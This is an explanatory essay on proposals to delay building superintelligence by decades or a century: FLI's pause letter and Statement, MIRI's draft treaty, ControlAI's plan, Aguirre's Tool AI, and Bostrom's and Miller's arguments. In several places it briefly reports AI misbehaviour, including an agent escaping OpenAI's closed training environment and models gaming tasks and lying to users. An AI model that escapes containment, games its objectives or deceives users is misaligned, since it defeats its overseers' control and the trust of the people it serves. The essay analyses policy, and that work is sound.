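# Waiting Decades or a Century Before Building Advanced AI

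## What a long delay would stop and what it would allow

A long delay means waiting about twenty years or more before anyone builds superintelligence, with the intention or the option of building it later. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. People who favour a long delay want governments to stop them while allowing most other AI.

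Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as driving a car or, in the case of AlphaFold from the Google laboratory DeepMind, predicting the structures of proteins. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general, because a single system can write, program and analyse images, and can do things nobody specifically trained it to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence is AI more capable than that. Definitions of AGI vary, however. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), sets the bar for "full" AGI at the level of top human experts in essentially everything, which no single person reaches. Aguirre also mentions leaked documents that reportedly show a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defining AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

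Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. It is hard partly because developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the system's goals off the weights afterwards. Aguirre divides the problem into working out what people want, getting a system to act on it consistently, and getting the system to hold to those wants rather than merely act as if it does. Good behaviour in tests is evidence of consistency, but much weaker evidence that the system would behave the same way once it no longer had to.

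A misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted in 2023 that this is a serious possibility by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

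The developers themselves forecast that the problem could arrive soon. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported in November that one of the company's models had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and said that an avalanche of advances in basic training methods could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns human control and comprehension (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Altman's remark deserves some discount because he has a company to promote, but OpenAI's conduct in September is harder to discount. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) escaped from the closed environment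 in which it was being trained. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### From no delay to never

Proposals for how long to wait cover every length from zero to forever.

- No delay: in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", within limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.
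- Months: an open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of at least six.
- About a decade: in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario, the US and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040.
- Twenty years or more: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a halt of "potentially decades".
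- A century or more: a wait on this scale would leave the decision to people not yet born.
- Never: a permanent ban has no provision for lifting it, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put a bill to outlaw superintelligence before the US Congress.

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause still influences the debate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre now leads and that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it that March. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then new. Aguirre (2024) recalled in *The Pause Letter* that more than 30,000 people signed. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

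The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause, which it did not expect to be long enough to make advanced AI safe. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff conceded that the new rules they wanted would take longer, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. They also argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Advocates of a twenty-year wait cannot make that argument, because a company or country that stops alone for that long will fall behind. A long delay therefore depends on agreement between rivals in a way that the six-month pause did not.

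### What stops, what continues and what ends the stop

The length of a proposed delay gives only a rough idea of what its supporters want. Two people can both ask for thirty years and disagree about whether companies may sell new chatbots next year. Understanding a proposal also requires knowing what would stop, what would continue, and what would end the delay.

Supporters of delay would prohibit different things. Some would prohibit superintelligence itself, but nobody can reliably tell before training a system whether it will have that capability. Others would limit a measurable quantity, such as the compute (processing power) used to train a model. Inspectors could measure compute, but it is only a proxy for the capabilities people fear, and better methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Others would prohibit a process. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on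 every country to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Many proposals combine these approaches, and some would stop development well short of superintelligence for safety. Scher and colleagues, for example, would halt progress before anyone has an AGI able to automate AI research.

A halt can end on a set date, end when certain conditions are met, or have no specified end. A date is simple and everyone can plan around it, but it arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted the halt. A conditional halt lasts until that reason for waiting has been addressed, but somebody has to judge when the conditions are met, and the halt could last two years or two hundred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes this approach when it asks for a moratorium "for as long as necessary". A conditional halt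 is therefore a long delay only for someone who expects the conditions to take decades to meet, which is a forecast about science and politics.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within weeks.

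Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher. Steve Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

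The scientific test concerns whether people can control a superintelligence. The public test would still block the project after researchers had solved that problem, if most people did not want the result. The Statement sets no threshold for either test. It does not specify who would declare a consensus, what share of the public would count as strong support, or whose public is meant, although the technology would affect every country. This vagueness is probably sensible in an open letter, since tens of thousands of people had to agree on the words, but it would be a serious gap in a law. The definition of the AI in question also varies. The Statement concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the accompanying press release has "most". Only the press release's wording would cover a system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed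 badly at the rest.

In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated course. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the figures, because a person can want regulation and still want their own country to build it first. The 64% figure is more useful because it shows majority support for the scientific test, at least as the institute worded it, though it gives little indication of what would satisfy the public test.

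Russell denied that the Statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and presented it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who signed it, reads it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) as covering only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence directly. He points out that many of the loudest critics believe superintelligence is more than a few years away. If they are right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect the industry until then. That is a fair point against those critics, but it has less force for anyone who accepts Altman and Pachocki's forecasts, under which the prohibition would start to restrict the industry almost at once.

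The signatories disagree about what should happen after the wait. Bengio writes of what science must establish in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he expects to get there eventually. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks it completely unnecessary. They can all support a conditional halt for now, because they would disagree about what to do only once both tests are met.

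OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 also contains conditions, so it is closer to the Statement than their places at opposite ends of the list above might suggest. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But as Constantin notes, they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach. While such details remain unsettled, development continues under the proposal, whereas the Statement would keep the development of superintelligence prohibited.

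### What would keep running

Most supporters of delay would leave existing models in service. The 2023 FAQs ruled out any ban on systems already on the market or on AI research as a whole, and Scher and colleagues would also preserve access to current AI. Medical AI, scientific AI and self-driving cars would continue. This would be a large industry. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if no larger ones followed.

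Aguirre has also given the fullest account of why these tools could safely stay. The argument distinguishes three properties that an AI system can have in varying degrees: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). So far, only humans combine all three at a high level. A machine that combined them at or above the level of top experts could replace people outright, because it would not need anyone to direct it, supply missing skills or check its work. Past that level, people could not predict or control it.

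Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that lack autonomy, generality or high ability. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A system that answers questions on any subject but takes no actions leaves the decisions to the user. A personal assistant of modest ability can be general and autonomous without being able to do much damage. Aguirre would close what the essay calls the gates only to systems that are high in all three properties. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning that they would answer for harm whether or not anyone could prove fault. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties would be exempt.

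Aguirre would back this with a cap on compute, set at first at 10²⁷ operations for training a model. That is about fifty times what GPT-4 took, which was about 2 × 10²⁵. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, or roughly a five-millionth of the cap. If those figures are roughly typical, a limit strict enough to hold back the largest general models would hardly restrict scientific AI like AlphaFold.

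"To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", Aguirre writes, since there are physicists already and good tools would make them faster. But the tools would not bring every benefit of superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still justified because almost everyone would get the benefits if humanity waited until it could build superintelligence safely, whereas a botched rush could end in an irreversible catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends heavily on the length of the wait. Almost everyone alive today would survive a five-year delay, but almost all of them would die before the end of a century-long one, so the case for waiting that long has to rest on the interests of later generations.

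Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties tend to rise together, so it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Events since 2025 support this. Companies had strong commercial reasons to give their general models more independence and have done so, and the system that escaped from OpenAI's closed environment was an agent. If a halt left the best models of late 2026 running, the world would arguably still have systems with a good measure of all three properties. Supporters of delay therefore have to decide whether "existing models" means every model that exists when the halt begins, or only those that still count as tools.

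A person who asks for a long delay is making a judgement about timing and readiness, and can still believe that AI's eventual benefits are enormous. The size of those benefits is one reason for care, since a catastrophe would destroy them too. The organisers of a 2026 campaign for a global slowdown write in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* that AI "could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity", and that it could also be the last. Aguirre, who would prevent the development of full AGI as well as superintelligence, leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day choose to build systems that act as "wise and powerful benefactors", once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

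## The case for waiting several decades

MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made one of the most detailed cases for waiting decades. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. Waiting could help because techniques and understanding can both change.

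Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this can work for superintelligence, because such a system could take control and leave nobody able to fix it. The builders would have to succeed on the first try, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's scientists rely too heavily on trial and error to do that.

They still reject a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, they say it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would evade the ban. They would not want the ban to last forever even if it could, because they guess that would take draconian control over what people think and do, and they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars. They write that they advocate a ban because they think superintelligence is dangerous,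 "not because we hate AI".

Their best plan is to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, until human researchers are capable enough to align superintelligence. How long they would wait therefore depends heavily on biology. If the enhancement has to begin before birth, the first enhanced researchers will need twenty-odd years to grow up. Someone who thinks unenhanced researchers could solve alignment needs a different reason for waiting so long.

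### Why MIRI's draft agreement allows for decades

In their November 2025 draft agreement for an international halt, Scher and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team argue that alignment is probably a hard problem, that nobody knows how hard, and that people will struggle to be confident in any solution. They conclude that governments should prepare for a halt of decades.

Scher and colleagues argue that alignment is hard by pointing to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still get models to produce material that developers had tried to block. Models also found unintended ways to score well on tasks, and lied to users despite developers' best efforts. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's closed environment in September 2026 suggests that such problems persist. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only when systems are so capable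 that humanity could not recover from a failure. These failures are good evidence that present methods are inadequate, but weaker evidence that better ones will take decades. Companies have worked on these problems for only a few years, while racing to release products, and a well-funded field without that pressure might do much better.

There is plenty of support for the claim that nobody knows how hard alignment is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while the rest put the chance lower. Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. But a probability of disaster can't be converted into a number of years to wait. Someone could believe, for example,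 that rushing would almost certainly be fatal but that ten careful years would be enough.

Researchers might also find a method that works without being able to tell that it does. More time would help, because they could criticize each other's proposals, repeat each other's experiments and discover flaws missed at first. But part of the doubt is about how a method will perform on systems more capable than any the halt would permit, so researchers could still be unsure about superintelligence even after thirty years of careful work had made them very sure about today's models.

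Scher and colleagues concede that a shorter pause, such as five years, "might reduce risk substantially" compared with the current race, but object that it might not be enough. They leave world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. Their concession makes the later decades harder to justify. If the first five years bring most of the benefit, only the remaining benefit can justify the next twenty-five, and the argument for a long halt includes no estimate of it.

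They also want time for problems that would persist even if researchers solved alignment quickly, including misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. An aligned superintelligence could make the last of these worse. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it, and a system that reliably did what those people wanted would give them enormous power over everyone else. This is a serious reason to wait, but they say only that leaders will probably want "at least years" for such problems, which is well short of decades. A society also never finishes dealing with concentrated power, so making that a precondition risks turning a long delay into an endless one.

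### Could governments end a long halt early?

Because it is uncertain how long a halt would need to last, Scher and colleagues design an agreement that permits a long one, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to take five, twenty or fifty years. A halt fixed at five years would end too soon in two cases out of three. A halt fixed at fifty years would always be long enough, but it would last forty-five years longer than needed if alignment took five years, and thirty years longer if it took twenty. A halt that ended when the work was done would avoid both errors, as long as people could recognise that moment and governments then acted on it.

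The draft's terms make the second of those doubtful. The agreement would last indefinitely. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but only an Executive Council could amend the agreement, and only by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either government could block an end to the halt. Scher and colleagues count this resistance to "short-term pressures to relax thresholds" as a strength. It is a strength for anyone who fears the halt will end too soon, but it weakens the assurance that leaders could end it early.

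The halt could also end too soon. Washington and Beijing could agree to lift it at any time, because the articles on revision and duration do not require any scientific test. Withdrawing alone would be much harder. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then began to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

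The historical examples in the draft are not very reassuring either. Scher and colleagues note that treaties of unlimited duration do not always last. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) gave way to the World Trade Organization, a stronger institution that took over its rules. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. The draft would need governments to agree that a danger had passed and lift the restrictions for that reason, which did not happen in either case.

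*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written by a critic of long pauses, estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. This is one person's guess, and the range is wide. Still, MIRI wants this kind of halt, and the draft's terms give some grounds for worrying that it would be hard to lift.

### A long halt or the option of one

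Uncertainty about how long alignment will take is a good reason to be *able* to halt for decades, but a weaker reason to plan on doing so. Scher and colleagues move between the two. They write that "we should prepare to pause for a long time", but present this conclusion as an answer to why the halt needs to be so long.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case for having the option to restrain AI development especially strong. Carlsmith calls preparing this option "building the brakes", and wants humanity to do so in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires restraint. MIRI proposes a similar "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects. In its 2026 *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI recommends starting with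 the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. People who disagree about the danger could support building an off switch, but MIRI considers a global halt the only sufficient response.

MIRI argues against building the ability to halt AI development and then waiting for evidence before using it. That ability may become less useful in the meantime. Developers cannot tell before training whether a new system will be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues want limits in place before anyone trains one. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. AI chips would also spread to more places during the wait, making a later halt harder to verify. MIRI adds that there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning.

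These are strong reasons to start a halt early, but they have little bearing on how long it should last. Somebody who expects alignment to take eight years could accept all of them, support a halt tomorrow and expect it to end in the mid-2030s. Scher and colleagues lean towards a longer forecast partly because they distrust the main shortcut, which is to have AI systems do the alignment research. They call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Uncertainty alone does not settle how long to wait, because waiting too long also causes harm, including deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

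### What would have to happen before the halt ended

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open. World leaders could add requirements about the social effects of AI. Some of these conditions would be much easier to measure than others.

| Possible condition | What people could measure | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
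| Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems | How often known faults still occur | Whether the solutions would work on superintelligence |
| Experts agree that the alignment methods work | Answers to surveys | Who counts as an expert, and how much agreement is enough |
| Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI | Results of security audits, and the number of chips under inspection | How much the inspectors have missed |
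| A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution | Whether the project exists and admits inspectors | How much caution is enough |
| Governments have dealt with unemployment, concentrated power and instability between countries | Employment, and perhaps some indicators of power | What level is acceptable, and what superintelligence would do to it |

The record of solved problems is probably the most useful of these, because it consists of results rather than opinions. But nobody has specified which problems count or how many years are enough, and researchers who chose their own problems could build an excellent record on easy ones. Governments could make the condition stricter by having outsiders name the problems in advance.

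Even under a strict agreement, researchers could build their track record only on weaker systems, because the agreement would ban the very advanced ones in which Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems. To justify building superintelligence, researchers would then need a good enough theory, and experts would have to agree on it before anyone had tested it at full scale. Inspectors could count chips far more easily than they could assess such a theory, but they would learn almost nothing from the count about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

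Unemployment raises a similar difficulty. Governments can measure it every month, but during the halt they would be measuring the effects of the AI that the agreement permits. The disruption that superintelligence might cause would come after the restrictions ended.

### ControlAI's twenty years

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan in an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

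ControlAI's plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they would create an international system strong enough to survive competition between countries and attempts by rogue groups to build superintelligence. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", people would develop transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to profoundly change the economy and science, while keeping it under human control as a tool. Miotti specified that this means "not super intelligence". ControlAI's plan is therefore less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares's about whether humanity should eventually build superintelligence.

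Researchers would spend much of the time developing a science of intelligence. Developers know that a model trained with more compute will generally be more capable, but Miotti pointed out that they cannot predict its exact abilities, such as how well it will write code or persuade people. Miotti compared this to the study of temperature before anyone had a clear way to measure it, and hopes that researchers will learn to predict what a system can do before they build it.

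The twenty-year figure is "essentially a forcing function" that made the planners ask whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long. Miotti did not derive it from an estimate of how long that science would take. Miotti also agreed with the interviewer that a definite number gives people something to unite around. The choice of twenty reflects how slowly governments act and how long new institutions take to build, with some allowance for people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Miotti thinks a fast, well-coordinated effort could finish sooner, but knows people who consider twenty years too short.

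This is a sensible way to design a policy, but it only loosely supports the figure of twenty years. A target of fifteen or thirty years would have disciplined the planners just as well. If anything, the comparison with temperature suggests a longer wait. Early thermometers appeared around 1600, and Lord Kelvin did not propose an absolute temperature scale until 1848. Nobody should expect the study of intelligence to take that long, since modern researchers are far more numerous and better equipped, but the example gives little reason to expect it to take only twenty years.

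There is no clear sign that ControlAI has since changed the figure. In *Designing the DIP*, it describes its later campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path*. This is only weak evidence that it still stands by twenty years, because it could have kept the principles and dropped the number.

Whether the measures would last that long is also in doubt. In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research contests on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. The entry *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* makes its own recommendations but says that even these would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. A reviewer highlighted its point that countries would have too little incentive to join the Phase 0 treaty. A contest entry is modest evidence, but this one applies the test for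 which Miotti wanted the number.

ControlAI's halt would still allow a great deal of AI to run. Miotti expects that even without superintelligence, AI will automate the vast majority of labour within the twenty years if progress continues at its current rate. If so, the halt would preserve much of AI's economic benefit but do little to delay the mass unemployment that Scher and colleagues want time to address.

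### A 10% risk and the standards of other industries

Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence soon would probably lead to extinction. Scher and colleagues argue to less pessimistic readers that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that accepting even that risk would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They observe that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

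*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024), which the draft cites, provides the figures for nuclear power. British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A 10% risk is a thousand times the upper limit and 100,000 times the lower one. Aviation has an even stricter standard. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, an aircraft would have to fly for about 12,000 years to accumulate a 10% risk.

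However, the nuclear limits are annual, while the 10% covers the whole development of advanced AI. A plant that ran at the upper limit for forty years would expose a neighbour to a total risk of about 0.4%. On that basis, the risk from AI is 25 times too high rather than a thousand.

The 10% is also much less reliable than the numbers that nuclear engineers use. Their numbers are based on the failure rates of pumps and valves and on decades of operating experience, whereas the figure for AI summarises opinions about something that has never happened. But the comparison would still hold if the experts had overestimated the risk tenfold, because 1% is two and a half times the forty-year total for the plant. A risk of 0.1% would fall below that total, but the nuclear limit concerns one person's risk of death, and most people would demand a much lower probability for an accident that killed everybody.

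Scher and colleagues overreach when they conclude that every other area of national security or public safety treats a 10% chance of catastrophe as unacceptable. Governments have run comparable risks with nuclear weapons. According to the adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The crisis is a warning rather than a standard to copy, but it shows that governments sometimes accept risks that nuclear safety regulators would reject. Patients also accept operations with a 10% risk of death when their illness is more dangerous. Whether AI should be compared to a power station depends partly on what humanity would lose by waiting.

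AI companies mostly do not apply the kind of risk limits used for nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular precautions, and do not cap the probability of harm. Many also assess "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to existing risk, but they measure it from different baselines. If each company compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones, every model could appear to add little risk while the total kept rising. Scher and colleagues have good reason to think that nobody in the industry is holding the overall danger to the standard of a nuclear power station.

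Under that standard, the length of the wait would depend on how fast the risk fell. Getting from 10% to one in 10,000 takes about ten halvings. If research during the halt halved the risk every year, the wait would last ten years. If each halving took five years, it would last fifty, and if each took ten, a century.

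## The case for waiting a century or more

Very slow progress on alignment could justify waiting a century, but the best-known arguments for waiting that long rest on other grounds. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argues for waiting because the change would be so momentous. An essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom implies that humanity has so much time ahead that a century hardly matters. Other writers doubt that people today have good enough values to use a superintelligence.

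### Miller's comparison with evolution

Miller has proposed a pause of "just a few centuries". Miller thinks advanced AI would be a major evolutionary transition, comparable to the appearance of multicellular life or human intelligence. Such transitions normally take hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of years, so three hundred years is very short by comparison.

When asked whether a pause of a few centuries was viable, Miller conceded that it might not be likely. The proposal was mainly meant to remind people how large the change would be, and to get them thinking on evolutionary timescales rather than the quarterly ones of technology companies.

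In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Miller compares alignment to the evolution of nervous systems that reliably served the interests of an animal's genes, which took tens or even hundreds of millions of years. People who built a superintelligence would, like the genes, rely on a far more capable system to act in their interests. Miller thinks that solving this might take ten years, a hundred or ten thousand, and asks what the hurry is. Miller would count another 10,000 years of civilisation without AI as a win, but welcomes narrow AI and would trust distant descendants who decided that they could control a superintelligence.

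The comparison with evolution is a good reason to take the transition seriously, but it tells us little about how long the transition should take. Evolution is slow because it depends on random variation, tested one generation at a time, whereas engineers can work out why something failed and fix it the next day. Animals took millions of years to evolve flight, but people landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

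A pause is also different from a slow transition. Evolutionary change was gradual, but if humanity waited three hundred years and then built superintelligence in two, the transition would still take two years. The analogy to evolution supports very gradual development at least as well as it supports a halt.

If aligning AI took as long as evolution has taken to align brains, a few centuries would be far too short. Miller points out that even after tens of millions of years of evolution, brains still pursue goals that lead to neither survival nor children, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. Miller also has a hunch that alignment is unsolvable in principle, which would be a reason never to build superintelligence.

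Miller's better argument is that we would lose little by waiting, because life is already very good for most people and the other existential risks are "relatively modest and manageable". This argument holds whatever happened in evolution. But the claim about other existential risks is open to serious dispute, and the case for a very long wait depends heavily on it.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

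Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. Stars are burning, and nobody is using their energy. On a conservative estimate, the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way could support 10²³ people at a time, so humanity forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling there. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total wellbeing, might conclude that speed matters most.

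Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk can justify a very long delay, because an existential catastrophe would destroy all of humanity's remaining future rather than the small part lost to a delay. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

To reconstruct the figure, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, each worth the same. If it launches superintelligence now, it reaches that future with probability p and can expect p × 1 billion good years. If it waits D years and that probability rises by one percentage point as a result, it can expect (p + 0.01) × (1 billion − D). The two are equal when D = 1 billion × 0.01 ÷ (p + 0.01). When p is 99%, so that waiting removes the last of the risk, D is 10 million years. When p is 50%, D is almost 20 million. If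 the future lasts several billion years, the acceptable delay grows in proportion.

By the same arithmetic, a thousand-year wait would be worthwhile if it improved the odds by one in a million, and a century's wait would be worthwhile if it improved them by just one in ten million.

These results depend on several assumptions. One is that a year in the distant future counts as much as this one. Bostrom allows for some discounting of later years, but a constant discount rate of even 1% a year would shrink the acceptable delay from 10 million years to a year or two. Another is the impersonal view, which gives full weight to future people whose existence depends on the choice. A third is that the delay adds no risk of its own.

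Bostrom reaches a different conclusion on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no loss. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. Bostrom considers a loss of that size comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding.

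However, life-extending technology might arrive in time for some existing people, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the probability below about 1%. Existing people would then have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they survived until the technology came. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, so speed would matter as well as safety. In Bostrom's later models of existing people's interests, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best wait is in most cases less than ten years.

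Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to develop faster, argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that the 2003 argument does not apply to AI. A large asteroid would leave a dead planet, Barnett writes, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might settle the galaxy themselves. The loss would then be the eight billion people alive today, not the 10²³ or more who might have followed. Some critics reply that AI successors might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would have no moral value. Barnett sees no justification for assuming that only biological brains can produce such value.

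Barnett is right that the argument needs some view of what the successors would be like, but a utilitarian does not have to be sure that their civilisation would be worthless. Suppose their civilisation has a 10% chance of being worthless and would otherwise be as good as a human one. Cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point would then be worth a tenth as much as before, which would still justify a delay of about a million years.

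Barnett's other demand is harder to meet. Supporters of delay would have to show that waiting changes the far future permanently and predictably, and does not merely postpone the same handover to AI. The tiny thresholds in the calculation add to this difficulty, because if improving the odds by one in ten million justifies waiting a century, then waiting would be a mistake if it worsened them by the same amount. Bostrom's essay gives utilitarians a strong reason to think that delay loses little value, but they still need evidence that waiting would make superintelligence safer.

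### The debate over a thousand-year pause

Some advocates of caution have applied this reasoning to AI. In one online debate, a participant argued that slowing down for a thousand years would be "totally worth it" if it raised the chance of success by about one percentage point. Another agreed that a 200-year wait would be worthwhile if it worked, but objected that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers add one to three percentage points of existential risk every decade. This background hazard continues while nobody builds superintelligence, and it accumulates over centuries.

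| Background hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | In 200 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% per decade | 26% | 46% | 95% |
| 1% per decade | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% per century | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Someone who thinks that building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe would gain almost nothing by waiting a century if other dangers posed a 1% risk per decade. Even if research removed the 10% risk completely, humanity would have only about a 90% chance of surviving the wait. Someone who put today's risk at 50% would do better to wait, provided that the risk fell below about 45% over the century. Both examples assume that a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers. If it would not, waiting would add less risk.

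Another reply was that a world able to hold a pause for centuries could probably prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics too. The remaining dangers would include natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put natural extinction risk below about one in a thousand per century, because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries. At that rate, waiting a century would add very little natural extinction risk, and waiting a thousand years would add at most about one percentage point, roughly what the first participant hoped to gain.

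Other risks would remain besides natural ones, including two mentioned in the same reply, a slide into authoritarian rule and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. There are no good figures for either, and the estimate of one to three points a decade is also a guess. Whether waiting a thousand years would be well worth it or close to suicidal depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

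### The long reflection

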